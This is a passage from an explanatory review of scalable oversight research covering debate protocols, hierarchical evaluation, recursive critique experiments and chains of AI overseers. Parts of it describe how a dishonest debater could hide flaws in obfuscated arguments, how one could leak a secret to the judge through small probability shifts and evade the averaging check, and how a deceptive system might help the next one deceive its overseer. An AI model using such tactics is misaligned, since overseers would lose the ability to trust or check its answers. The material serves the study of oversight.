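The 1/√N_l from imperfect chapters is smaller than 1/N_l^(1/4), so the total shortfall is on the order of

1/N_l^(1/4) + 1/√N_h.

| Low-level error | Chapter comparisons, current-execution question | Chapter comparisons, idealised question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 million |

The proof is probably why the idealised question looks so much less efficient in these figures. Its cross term allows the noise in all the answers to line up with the bias. Since (v + b)² ≤ 2v² + 2b² for any two numbers, and the same inequality holds for the expression in the proof, doubling the noise and bias terms covers the cross term. E² is then on the order of 1 + N_h/N_l, and the shortfall is again 1/√N_l + 1/√N_h. This improvement isn't in the paper, which has no lower bound to show that the slower rate is necessary. The idealised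 question may therefore be less efficient by only a constant factor.

If comparisons of chapters are enough without any outline questions, the rate is simply 1/√N_l.

### The bonus flattens the curve

The constants are a more serious problem. With comparisons, the system can't add the bonus for reaching a goal to a score, so Yan and Lipton assume that instructions can make the historian give reaching the goal as much weight as necessary. That weight must again be at least 2 × H_h × H_l, and their detailed conditions require it to grow as 1/ε for greater accuracy.

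In the 400-page essay, a chapter that reaches its goal would then be at least 800 units better than an otherwise equal chapter that doesn't. The slope of the logistic curve at a difference of 800 is about e⁻⁸⁰⁰, so 1/α has 348 digits. Even a tiny essay with two chapters of two steps each needs a bonus of 8, which makes 1/α² about 9 million. Yan and Lipton treat this factor as a constant in their rates.

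A natural fix would be for the historian to check first whether each chapter reaches its goal, then compare only the chapters that do. The bonus would no longer be part of the comparison, but the proof would need to change.

### When every part is right and the whole is wrong

Yan and Lipton assume that the essay's utility is the sum of the utilities of its parts. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, study the case where combining the parts can also introduce errors. Their models solve simple problems, combine the answers into labels for harder problems, train on those labels and repeat. The process involves no people, but it raises the same question of how local errors affect the whole.

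They prove that the error rate of a combined answer is at most

P(at least one part is wrong) + P(correct parts give a wrong whole).

The second term can be large even if every part is right. One of their tasks is adding long numbers by splitting them into blocks. To add 1160 and 2245, the procedure computes 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then joins the results to get 33105. The correct answer is 3405, because the 1 in 105 should be carried over to the 33. Similarly, two chapters could each give a sound estimate of war deaths while counting some of the same people, and an essay that added the estimates would count those people twice.

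When Shin and colleagues filtered out sums with a carry between blocks, the models kept improving and even learned to solve such sums. Filtering didn't solve a similar problem in another task, finding the longest run of a repeated symbol. When a run crossed the join between two strings and was three symbols longer than any run within either string, accuracy was close to zero with or without the filter. The combined labels never contained a run longer than those in the parts, so the model had no correct examples of these cases to learn from. Judgements of single chapters may likewise provide no examples of faults that exist only between chapters.

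Small error rates in the parts can also produce a large error rate in the whole. If the combination rule is valid and errors can't cancel out, the error rate of the whole lies between the highest error rate of any part and the sum of all the parts' error rates. With 20 chapters that are each wrong 5% of the time, the whole is wrong between 5% and 100% of the time, or 64% if the errors are independent. In a task of finding routes through connected rooms, one model started with 79.9% accuracy on single rooms and another with 99.4%. After twelve rounds of training on combined routes, the first averaged 19.4% accuracy on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms and the second averaged 80.9%.

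### Choosing the right step at every stage

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for a system that solves a problem in up to L steps, generating several candidates at each step and picking one. If the chance of a bad pick is at most η at every step the system reaches, the chance of overall failure is at most Lη. The steps needn't be independent, so an early choice can affect how hard later ones are.

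Repeated comparisons can make the local choice reliable. Suppose a judge prefers a useful candidate to a useless one with probability at least ½ + σ. A majority vote of r independent comparisons then picks the wrong one with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). With σ = 0.1, about 150 votes keep the chance of error below 5% for a single step. To keep the chance of any error below 5% over 20 steps, each step's error rate must be 20 times smaller, which takes about 300 votes per step. The number of votes per step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

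This assumes that some useful candidate is available and the votes are independent. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested the approach mostly on complete solutions, so the experiments provide little evidence about how errors combine over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of tasks in one attempt. With eight attempts, at least one was correct on 79.0% of tasks, and AI judges choosing among the eight raised the success rate to 76.4%. One comparison per pair gave 75.5%, three gave 76.2%, and further judging added little.

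Giving the judge more information can help more than adding votes. In a test with another model's solutions, access to the surrounding code raised the judge's edge σ from 0.04 to 0.09. Since the number of votes needed is proportional to 1/σ², this has about the same effect as collecting five times as many votes. The result is also relevant to the reading limit, because the judge did better when it could see more than the part in question.

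### What a width test would cost inside a hierarchy

Hier-REGIME makes a fixed number of queries, even if many of the answers are predictable. A width test could skip the predictable ones, but none of these papers calculates how many queries it would need in a hierarchy. A rough estimate, not a theorem, starts from Wang and colleagues' query bound for the preference-to-reward interface, which is d²/(α²ε²) for a reward tolerance of ε.

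Suppose an essay has L chapters and the total error must stay below ε. If errors add, each chapter's error can be at most ε/L, so the bound for each utility model becomes

d² / (α²(ε/L)²) = L² × d²/(α²ε²).

With d = 5, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, a single chapter needs 62,500 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. Twenty chapters need 25 million in total if they share one utility model, and 500 million if each needs its own, because the factor is then L³.

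The L² factor comes from requiring the same absolute accuracy for a longer essay. If an error of 0.1 per chapter is acceptable however long the essay is, the factor disappears. If errors in different chapters were independent, they would partly cancel, and the factor would be closer to L. But chapters that share a utility model also share its mistakes, and a system that picks the outline with the highest estimated utility will tend to pick chapters that the model overrates.

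The interface would also need the same reference chapter for every sub-task. Separate references would bring back the unknown constants, and the system still couldn't determine whether the economic or the diplomatic argument was better.

The table compares how many answers are needed to estimate utility differences with how many are needed only to choose the better candidate. It assumes one pair of candidates per chapter, independent answers and a 5% chance of failure for the whole essay. The figures for estimating use Hoeffding's inequality with α = 0.2 and a total error of 0.1, and those for choosing assume an edge of σ = 0.1.

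| Chapters | Comparisons per chapter to choose the better candidate | Comparisons per chapter to estimate the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 4,600 |
| 5 | 230 | 170,000 |
| 20 | 300 | 3.3 million |

Choosing is so much easier because the required edge doesn't shrink as the essay gets longer. Choosing is enough when the system can pick the better draft of each chapter separately. But an outline often involves trade-offs, such as a stronger opening that weakens two later chapters. To decide from judgements of chapters alone whether such a trade-off is worthwhile, the system has to know how large each difference is.

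## Debate with an unreliable human judge

In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer until their dispute comes down to one small claim, and the human judges only that claim. A historian judging an essay this way would read a single passage, whereas judging it chapter by chapter requires reading all of it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. It is a form of recursive evaluation because the verdict on one claim stands in for a verdict on the whole answer.

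Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove a guarantee that covers both noisy answers and recursive evaluation, but not width-based querying. Later debate theorems handle harder arguments but assume that the human always gives the same answer to the same question. In all of these results, the human answers yes-or-no questions, which can include comparisons, such as whether the first of two drafts is better.

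### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose system A defends a chapter's conclusion with an argument of 1,024 steps, and system B disputes it. In one protocol, A states what the argument has established by its midpoint, and B picks the half it disputes. They repeat this on that half. After ten rounds, one step remains, and the human checks it.

Cross-examination gets there at once:

1. A writes out all 1,024 steps.
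2. B names one step that it considers wrong, along with the earlier steps that it relies on.
3. The human reads only these and decides whether the step follows.

If the conclusion is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from those before it, and B can find that step by working through the argument. If every step is right, every objection fails. The human reads only one step, however long the argument is. An honest debater needs little more computing than solving the problem takes, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

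The human has to answer only if B objects. This resembles a width test, except that the trigger is a disagreement between two competing systems rather than between utility functions that fit earlier answers. Answers from one debate also don't reduce the number of questions in the next.

### A judge whose answers are random

People often disagree about whether a step in an argument is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model the human as a random oracle. It answers yes to each question with a probability fixed for that question, and each answer is independent, as if it came from a randomly chosen person. A claim counts as true if the full argument, with a human answering at every step, would end in a yes more than two-thirds of the time, and as false if it would do so less than a third of the time.

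The protocol works through the argument in order:

1. A states the probability p̂ that a person would say yes at this step.
2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole part. The result is uniformly random if either number is, so neither side can rig it.
3. A records a yes if the result is at most p̂ and a no otherwise. Later steps build on the recorded answer.
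4. B may stop the debate and contest p̂.
5. If B does so, the judge collects r human answers to that one question. A loses if the share of yeses differs from p̂ by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise.
6. If B never stops the debate, the last recorded answer decides it.

For example, A might review the research on caffeine and learning but leave out one study, claiming that 75% of people would call it flawed. If B contests this, people assess only that study, and A wins if close to 75% of them find a flaw.

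### Why small errors don't grow

A could misstate every probability by too little for the judge to notice, and over a long argument these errors might add up. The theorem rules this out with a stability condition. If every human probability changes by at most ε, the probability of a final yes must change by less than Kε, for some constant K.

Some arguments fail this condition badly. Suppose an argument uses 100 yes-or-no answers, and each flips independently with probability 1%. The expected share of yeses moves by at most one percentage point, but a conclusion that depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even changes 43% of the time.

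The proof sets d to 150K, rounded up. When the claim is true, an honest A wins for these reasons:

1. A simulates the human often enough to get every probability right to within 1/(8d), with an overall chance of failure of at most 2%.
2. The recorded answers then look like those of a slightly different human, whose probabilities are off by less than 1/d. By stability, this lowers the chance of a final yes by at most K/d, or 1/150.
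3. If B contests a step anyway, the judge's sample supports A at least 98% of the time.
4. A therefore wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × 0.98², or about 63%.

When the claim is false, A can change the outcome only by misstating some probability by more than this amount, and an honest B will contest that misstatement. The published theorem guarantees that the honest side wins with probability at least 60%, whether the claim is true or false. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority verdict of 150 debates is right at least 95% of the time.

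The number of human answers grows as K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. The constant is enormous, though. The protocol sets r = 192d² ln 100, which is about 20 million answers to a single question when K = 1, and 2 billion when K = 10. Much of this is slack in the proof. If errors could shift the outcome by 0.05 instead of 1/150, Hoeffding's inequality would bring r down to about 59,000 for K = 1, and the honest side would still win 57% of the time. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified the theorem with the proof checker Lean, using different constants.)

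### Ten claims and a judge who is right 70% of the time

In the random-oracle model, people's answers define what is correct, so people as a whole can't be mistaken. Suppose instead that a chapter rests on ten claims, each true or false regardless of people's answers, and that the chapter is right only if all ten are true. A historian judges each claim correctly 70% of the time.

A historian who checks each of a chapter's ten claims once, and accepts the chapter only if all ten seem true, accepts a flawless chapter 2.8% of the time. Taking a majority vote on each claim helps, but 95% confidence in the whole chapter requires 67 independent answers per claim, or 670 in all.

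In a debate, B points to one claim. If the chapter is wrong and B knows which claim is false, each of the judge's answers supports the objection with probability 70%. If the chapter is right, that probability is 30% whichever claim B picks. A majority vote of 38 answers distinguishes the two cases with 95% confidence. For a chapter with a hundred claims, checking every claim would take about 9,600 answers, while the debate would still take 38.

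The 70% accuracy has to hold for every claim, not just on average. If historians judge a claim about one obscure treaty correctly only 40% of the time, B can object to that claim in a chapter with no errors, and extra votes will make the wrong verdict more likely.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, build the rate of human mistakes into the protocol itself. A single AI system defends a claim, and a person checks parts of it. Suppose the person carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, and a correct check passes a false claim with probability at most q. Then a false claim passes with probability at most

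q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Each pass multiplies the evidence for the claim by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ and rejects it at the first failure. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, however the AI adapts its answers. If the AI always responds adequately, a true claim that needs n passes is accepted with probability at least cⁿ.

With ten claims, a random check misses a single false one 90% of the time, so q = 0.9 and, with c = 0.7, q̄ = 0.93. Reducing the chance of false acceptance to 5% takes 42 passes in a row. The formula then guarantees a flawless chapter only about a 1 in 3 million chance of acceptance.

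Repeating each check makes the method work. If a majority of 71 answers decides each check, 29 checks keep false acceptance below 5% and accept a flawless chapter at least 90% of the time. This takes about 2,060 answers, three times as many as checking every claim one by one, because random checks often select the same claims again.

Small checks work better when each one is more likely to expose an error. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking a matrix product, using assumed human error rates. Multiplying the matrices directly limits the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most 6.2%. Five random tests that each catch an error at least half the time lower that limit to 3.3% with the same total effort. They also accept a correct product at least 91% of the time.

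### Flaws that neither debater can find

The debate needed only 38 answers because B knew which claim was false. A dishonest A can try to keep B from knowing this. Suppose A says that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes. A splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. B can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so both sides know that one of the ten claims is false. But finding which one would require factoring the number, which neither can do in a reasonable time.

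This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in debate experiments. If B has to guess which of the chapter's ten claims is false, B objects to the right one 10% of the time. The historian then upholds 34% of objections to a false chapter and 30% of objections to a true one. Telling these rates apart takes about 3,700 answers.

Cross-examination avoids the problem by making A write out an argument that B can check step by step. This excludes arguments that are too long to write out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let A split a claim repeatedly without writing out every part, and they excuse B from finding the flaw:

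1. A answers the question, and B gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. A splits the claim into subclaims, and B assigns probabilities to every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. A says whether B's earlier probability for the main claim was too high, too low or about right. A gains if B's new probabilities bear this out, in proportion to the size of the inconsistency, and loses if they point the other way.
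4. A chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round.
5. In the last round, the human's judgement takes the place of B's new probabilities.

In the prime-number example, B can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each claim is then 90% likely to be true, although the main claim is certainly false. Whichever claim A picks is probably true, so B's error is only 0.1. If A hides the flaw again one level down, the error shrinks to 0.01, so A gains almost nothing.

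A dishonest B could give the same probabilities when all ten claims are true. An honest A could prove any one of them, but that too would expose an error of only 0.1. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. A conclusion that needs all ten claims has ρ = 10. If an argument isn't stable enough, A may lose while telling the truth, but A still can't earn much on average from a false argument.

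After d levels, an honest A is guaranteed an expected reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and three levels. The bound on B's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q = 10, so each claim can be split into only a few subclaims. The human in this model always gives the same answer to a given question, and the probabilities represent only B's uncertainty.

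### Letting sensitivity choose the question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced B's probabilities with a simple sampling rule. A splits the claim and says which subclaims are true. B then gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total for all the subclaims is the argument's sensitivity, ρ. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, A loses immediately. Otherwise B draws a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a human can judge it.

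Suppose the chapter's conclusion needs only six of its ten claims, and A says that nine are true. The conclusion is wrong only if at least four of those nine are false. B can give each of the nine a weight of ¼, so ρ is 2.25. If the conclusion is wrong, B can pick one of the nine at random and get a false claim with probability at least 4/9, which is 1/ρ, without knowing which claims are false.

Over d levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. The table shows how many debates are needed for a 95% chance of catching a lie in a three-level argument.

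| How each claim depends on its subclaims | Sensitivity ρ | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Needs six of ten, and A claims nine | 2.25 | 33 |
| Needs a majority, and A claims two-thirds | 4 | 191 |
| Needs all ten | 10 | 2,995 |
| Needs 50 of 99, and A claims exactly 50 | 50 | 374,000 |

The October protocol also gives a stronger equilibrium guarantee than prover-estimator debate, which relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which A commits to a strategy and B finds the best reply. B's winning strategy may depend on A's in complicated ways, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. In the October protocol, honest play is a dominant strategy for every individual question, meaning that it is best whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues expect the stronger guarantee to make training more stable, but they report no experiments.

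The protocol is also provably instance-optimal. The lower bound applies to each argument separately, whereas a typical one shows only that some questions are hard. If every split in an argument with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 0.9ρᵈ human judgements for that argument. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 58 judgements.

A method that uses fewer questions will probably miss some set of final claims whose reversal would change the conclusion, so it can't establish whether those claims are true. The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so the answer to one question reveals nothing about any other. The proof also counts the judgements that B simulates privately, so it doesn't contradict cross-examination, where the judge checks a single step but B may have worked through the whole argument.

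In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) let one AI system, without a second debater, prove the result of a computation that uses human answers. One condition is that the result does not change when a small share of the answers are wrong. If it does not change when any 10% of them are wrong, its sensitivity is at most 10.

Noisy answers would increase the number of judge answers that the October protocol needs. With a perfect judge, one lost debate proves that A lied. If the judge is right 70% of the time, A loses 30% of debates even when telling the truth, and lying raises that rate by as little as 0.4/ρᵈ. The number of answers needed to detect such a small change grows as ρ²ᵈ and is about 153,000 for ρ = 4 and three levels. A majority vote of 104 answers in each of the 191 debates would take about 20,000. These figures come from a rough calculation, not a theorem, and assume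 that the answers are independent.

### Counting inspected bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. The definition assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misreads a bit, so it does not account for noise in human answers.

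If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must inspect at least log₂ n bits. The judge can choose between two next positions based on the value of each inspected bit, so a judge who inspects ℓ bits can reach at most about 2^ℓ different positions across all possible inputs. With fewer than log₂ n inspections, some bit could never affect the verdict.

Cross-examination comes close to this limit. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer. A writes down the output of every gate, and B names one that is wrong. The judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate B means, then three more for its output and two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

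More generally, the problems that debate can decide efficiently are exactly those for which the judge needs to inspect on the order of log n bits. The result shows how little of a transcript a judge has to read, but not how many people must answer a question on which they disagree. Most of the 23 bits only indicate where to look. If the judge misread each bit with probability 1%, at least one would be wrong in 21% of debates.

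### From equilibrium to regret

All these theorems describe what happens when the debaters play well. They don't bound how many debates the systems need to learn to play well, or how many wrong answers win in the meantime. A regret bound includes those losses from the first round. This matters in practice because Brown-Cohen and colleagues would use human judges only during training. Afterwards, A and B would debate without a human, and people would trust A's answer unless B objected.

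Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) connect the two kinds of result in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*. They measure a debater's regret by how much more it would have won with the best single strategy in hindsight. Because debate is a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the two debaters' average regrets add up to the total they could gain by each switching alone from their average strategy to the best reply to the other's. As both regrets shrink, the average strategies approach an equilibrium.

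After T debates, the algorithm has regret on the order of √(T ln N), where N is the number of possible strategies. If a strategy is a single reply of 500 characters, at 8 bits each, N is 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ and ln N is about 2,800. Ignoring constants, it would then take about 1.1 million debates to bring average regret per debate down to 0.05.

With cross-examination, the honest strategy wins at least 60% of debates against any opponent, so an honest side with an average regret of 0.05 wins at least 55%, including its early mistakes. Over the whole of training, the verdicts would therefore be right at least 55% of the time. If the debates cover different questions, though, each strategy has to be a rule for answering all of them, which makes N far larger.

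The algorithm also needs a subroutine that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far, after adding random noise to the rewards. Without the noise, no efficient algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √N, which is too large to be useful here. A language model only approximates this subroutine. In a test on 100 reading questions, with a language model playing the debaters and the judge, adding randomness to both the rewards and the debaters' choice of words increased the number of correct verdicts (p = 0.045).

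This is the debaters' regret, measured in debates won rather than the utility of the answers, so a debater who exploits a judge's blind spot can still have low regret.

The proof for prover-estimator debate uses a regret bound in another way. It starts with equal probabilities for B and corrects them whenever A could tell them from the truth by a margin of at least δ. Each correction is a step of an online learning algorithm, whose regret bound limits the number of steps. For ten subclaims and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 920,000. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this procedure efficiently, because each correction requires knowing the truth. The bound shows that a good B of limited size exists, but training may not find it.

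### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even at equilibrium, a debater may have several ways to win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debater who proves that a bridge is unsafe but picks evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also comes to believe that maintenance was neglected, which the debate was not meant to test.

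They study this in the random-oracle protocol. A knows a secret with two possible values and signals which one it is by shifting every stated probability up or down by Δ. If Δ is below 1/(16d), this barely changes A's chance of winning. Over T steps, the information A reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it approaches the whole secret.

With the published tolerance and K = 1, Δ must stay below about 0.0004, so the theorem guarantees substantial leakage only after about 6 million steps. The looser tolerance that cut the judge's sample to 59,000 answers would leave more room for hidden messages and lower that figure to about 100,000 steps.

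Holland and colleagues propose letting B also contest A's average error over the last W steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a constant shift, so the protocol can catch shifts of 1/(d√W) or more. A debater who shifts its probabilities that much wins at most 1 debate in 150, while an honest one defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of debates. The window has to be longer than 256 steps to catch any shift small enough to escape the original check, and longer windows mean more work for the judge. A debater could also evade the test by alternating upward and downward shifts in a pattern that carries the secret, since these would cancel in the average.

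## Do people judge critiques more reliably? Experiments on recursive evaluation

The guarantees for debate and for hierarchies assume that people can judge one claim or one chapter better than a whole essay. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests the related idea that critiquing a critique is easier than critiquing the original answer, and that each further level is easier again. Its experiments cover noisy human judgements and up to three levels of recursive evaluation, but not width-based querying. The paper measures accuracy and doesn't prove a guarantee.

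### From answers to critiques of critiques

In the first experiment, people did the work at every level:

1. At the response level, a person answers a multiple-choice question and explains why.
2. At the critique level, a person reads two responses, assesses them and answers the question.
3. At the second critique level, a person reads the two responses and two critiques of them, then answers the question.
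4. At the third level, a person also reads two second-level critiques.

The 32 participants were graduates, most of them full-time data annotators. Each of the five tasks had 64 questions, with a limit of 20 minutes per question at each level. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns show majority votes that take about as much work as one second-level critique, which builds on two responses and two critiques.

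| Task | Response | Critique | Second-level critique | Vote of five responses | Vote of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| School maths | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |
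| Average | 64.3 | 75.7 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 78.8 |

People also became faster and more confident at each level. The average time per question fell from 16.8 minutes for a response to 15.4 for a critique and 13.8 for a second-level critique, while average confidence rose from 3.6 to 3.9 and then 4.0 on a five-point scale. In maths, however, second-level critiques took about a minute longer than responses.

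Wen and colleagues report no error bars. With 64 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way for a score of 61% and 7 points for a score of 91%. Averaging the five tasks narrows it. If the results at each level were independent, the margin would be about 7 points for the 11.4-point rise from response to critique and about 6 for the further rise of 4.6 points, so only the first rise is clearly larger than sampling error. The true margins are probably smaller, since every level used the same questions. The second rise also appeared in all five tasks, which would happen 1 time in 32 if each task were equally likely to go up or down.

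The advantage over voting is weaker. Second-level critiques beat the vote of five responses by an average of 4.5 points and the vote of critiques by 1.6, both within the margin of error. But people did more than count earlier answers. They scored about 6 points higher than the 74.1% they would have averaged by copying the majority of the two responses and two critiques.

Only English and maths had a third level. At that level, accuracy rose to 67.2% in English (four more correct answers out of 64) and 93.8% in maths (two more). The best vote with equal effort got at most three fewer questions right.

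These figures don't show that judging a critique is less noisy than judging an answer. At every level, people could see the question and all the earlier work, and could solve the problem themselves. The accuracy at each level therefore measures how well people answer with more and more help. In the debate and hierarchy theorems, by contrast, the human reads only a small part of the work, so a test of that assumption would have to hide the rest.

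### When an AI writes the earlier levels

The second experiment used harder maths and English questions. Two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, wrote the responses and critiques, and people did only the last step. The table averages the results over both tasks and both models.

| Level | People's accuracy | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 39.1% | 56.8% |
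| Critique | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Second-level critique | 64.5% | 61.9% |
| Third-level critique | 64.1% | Not tested |

Nearly all the improvement came when people first saw the AI's responses. From the second to the third level, accuracy fell in three of the four conditions and rose in the other.

Wen and colleagues compared people at each level with the AI one level below. People were ahead in 10 of 12 comparisons, by about 4 points on average. A harder test compares people with the AI doing the same job from the same kind of material. On that test, people led by about 6 points in maths and trailed by less than 1 point in English, so a human overseer added nothing measurable on the English questions.

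The experiment also left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. The ones it always got wrong matter most for oversight, because if every response contains the same mistake, the critiques may well repeat it, and the person at the top may never see the right answer.

A third experiment, with AI models at every level, shows how this can happen. When Qwen2.5-14B critiqued two responses, it gave the correct answer 98% of the time if both were correct, 56% if only one was, and 1% if neither was. The rates at the next level were almost the same. The model mostly repeated the answer its inputs shared, and it did little better than chance when they differed.

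### What makes a critique useful

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critique leads to better labels. In their experiment, which had no human participants, a strong AI model answered programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged each answer right or wrong. In one condition, the judge read the answer and the strong model's defence of it. In the other, the judge also read the arguments of a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer.

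The labels were scored by macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong answers equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three pairings where the score rose, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is useful in training, where approving a wrong answer rewards the mistake.

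In those pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic's opinion to read. For one judge, gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that involved any checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Since the two conditions always held or failed together, we can't tell from these five pairings whether either one alone would be enough.

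Rebuttals added little in the successful pairings, where judges reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether they read the full debate or only the opening statements. One round of criticism provided most of the benefit, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

People may make poor use of help when they already know the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that an AI was usually but not always right, then measured how well they caught its mistakes.

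In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a first answer, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. When asked directly beforehand, GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

The conversations raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but copying the AI's original answers would have scored 75%. Participants were right about 82% of the time when the AI's original answer was right and 38% of the time when it was wrong. Some of those successes owed little to oversight, because in 20 of the 72 cases where people avoided the AI's error, the AI had argued for the right answer during the conversation.

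Pooling more answers wouldn't solve this problem. If those two rates held for every question, a large majority vote would match the AI's original answers and so be 75% accurate.

Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They caught more of the AI's errors than the others did, but they were not significantly more accurate overall (73% against 69%).

People in the second study had more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to each assess GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of AI-written research questions meant to help them check GPT-4's answer.

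The list didn't help. People with it averaged 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. In the first wave of 67 people, the group with the list did significantly worse, but this difference disappeared in the second wave, which had new instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing their research, and the bonus didn't prevent this. The list reduced people's trust in GPT-4's right answers but not in its wrong ones. The list itself may have been part of the problem, because experts thought only about 40% of its questions would help a non-expert.

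Recchia and colleagues attribute this result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. For example, a historian who confirms three dates in a chapter may come to trust its conclusion, even though the dates don't support it. The study can't rule out the alternative that online sources on these difficult subjects misled people regardless of what GPT-4 had written. Testing this would require randomly assigning some people to do the research without seeing GPT-4's answer. Ten extra people did work without AI, but they were not part of the randomised experiment. They averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

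These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, who found in 2022 that people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that data and found that people did worse on factual questions when they exchanged more than one message with the model. The participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy stops working once the model can answer every question they can.

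### How many levels of overseer

Recursive evaluation can also use a chain of overseers. A trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled the chance that such a chain succeeds.

They describe each check as a game and rate the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. An overseer with score E_G beats an opponent with score E_H with probability

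p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model in different units. A lead of 400 Elo points equals a utility difference of ln 10, or about 2.3, and gives a 91% chance of winning.

In the debate experiments, two AI debaters defended opposite answers for three rounds, and an AI judge picked the winner. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but hardly more persuasive debaters. That is a good sign for oversight, but when the overseen system was 400 points above the overseer in general ability, the estimated success rate was only 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who guesses at random.

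With n levels, each overseer handles only 1/n of the total gap in ability. But every check must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each level. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides.

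| Levels | Gap at each level | Chance of success at each level | Chance that every level succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |
| 16 | 50 | 88% | 13% |

Four levels give the best chance of success. With fewer, each overseer faces too strong an opponent, and with more, there are too many chances to fail. If the total gap doubles to 1,600 points, the best number of levels is eight, and the chance of success drops to 11%. If the game gives overseers no advantage at equal ability, a single level is best.

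The model treats the checks as separate games. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real checks may depend on each other, which could make errors grow or shrink. For example, a system that deceives its overseer might then help the next system do the same. All the players were AI models, so the success rates don't include human error.

### Experts who barely agree

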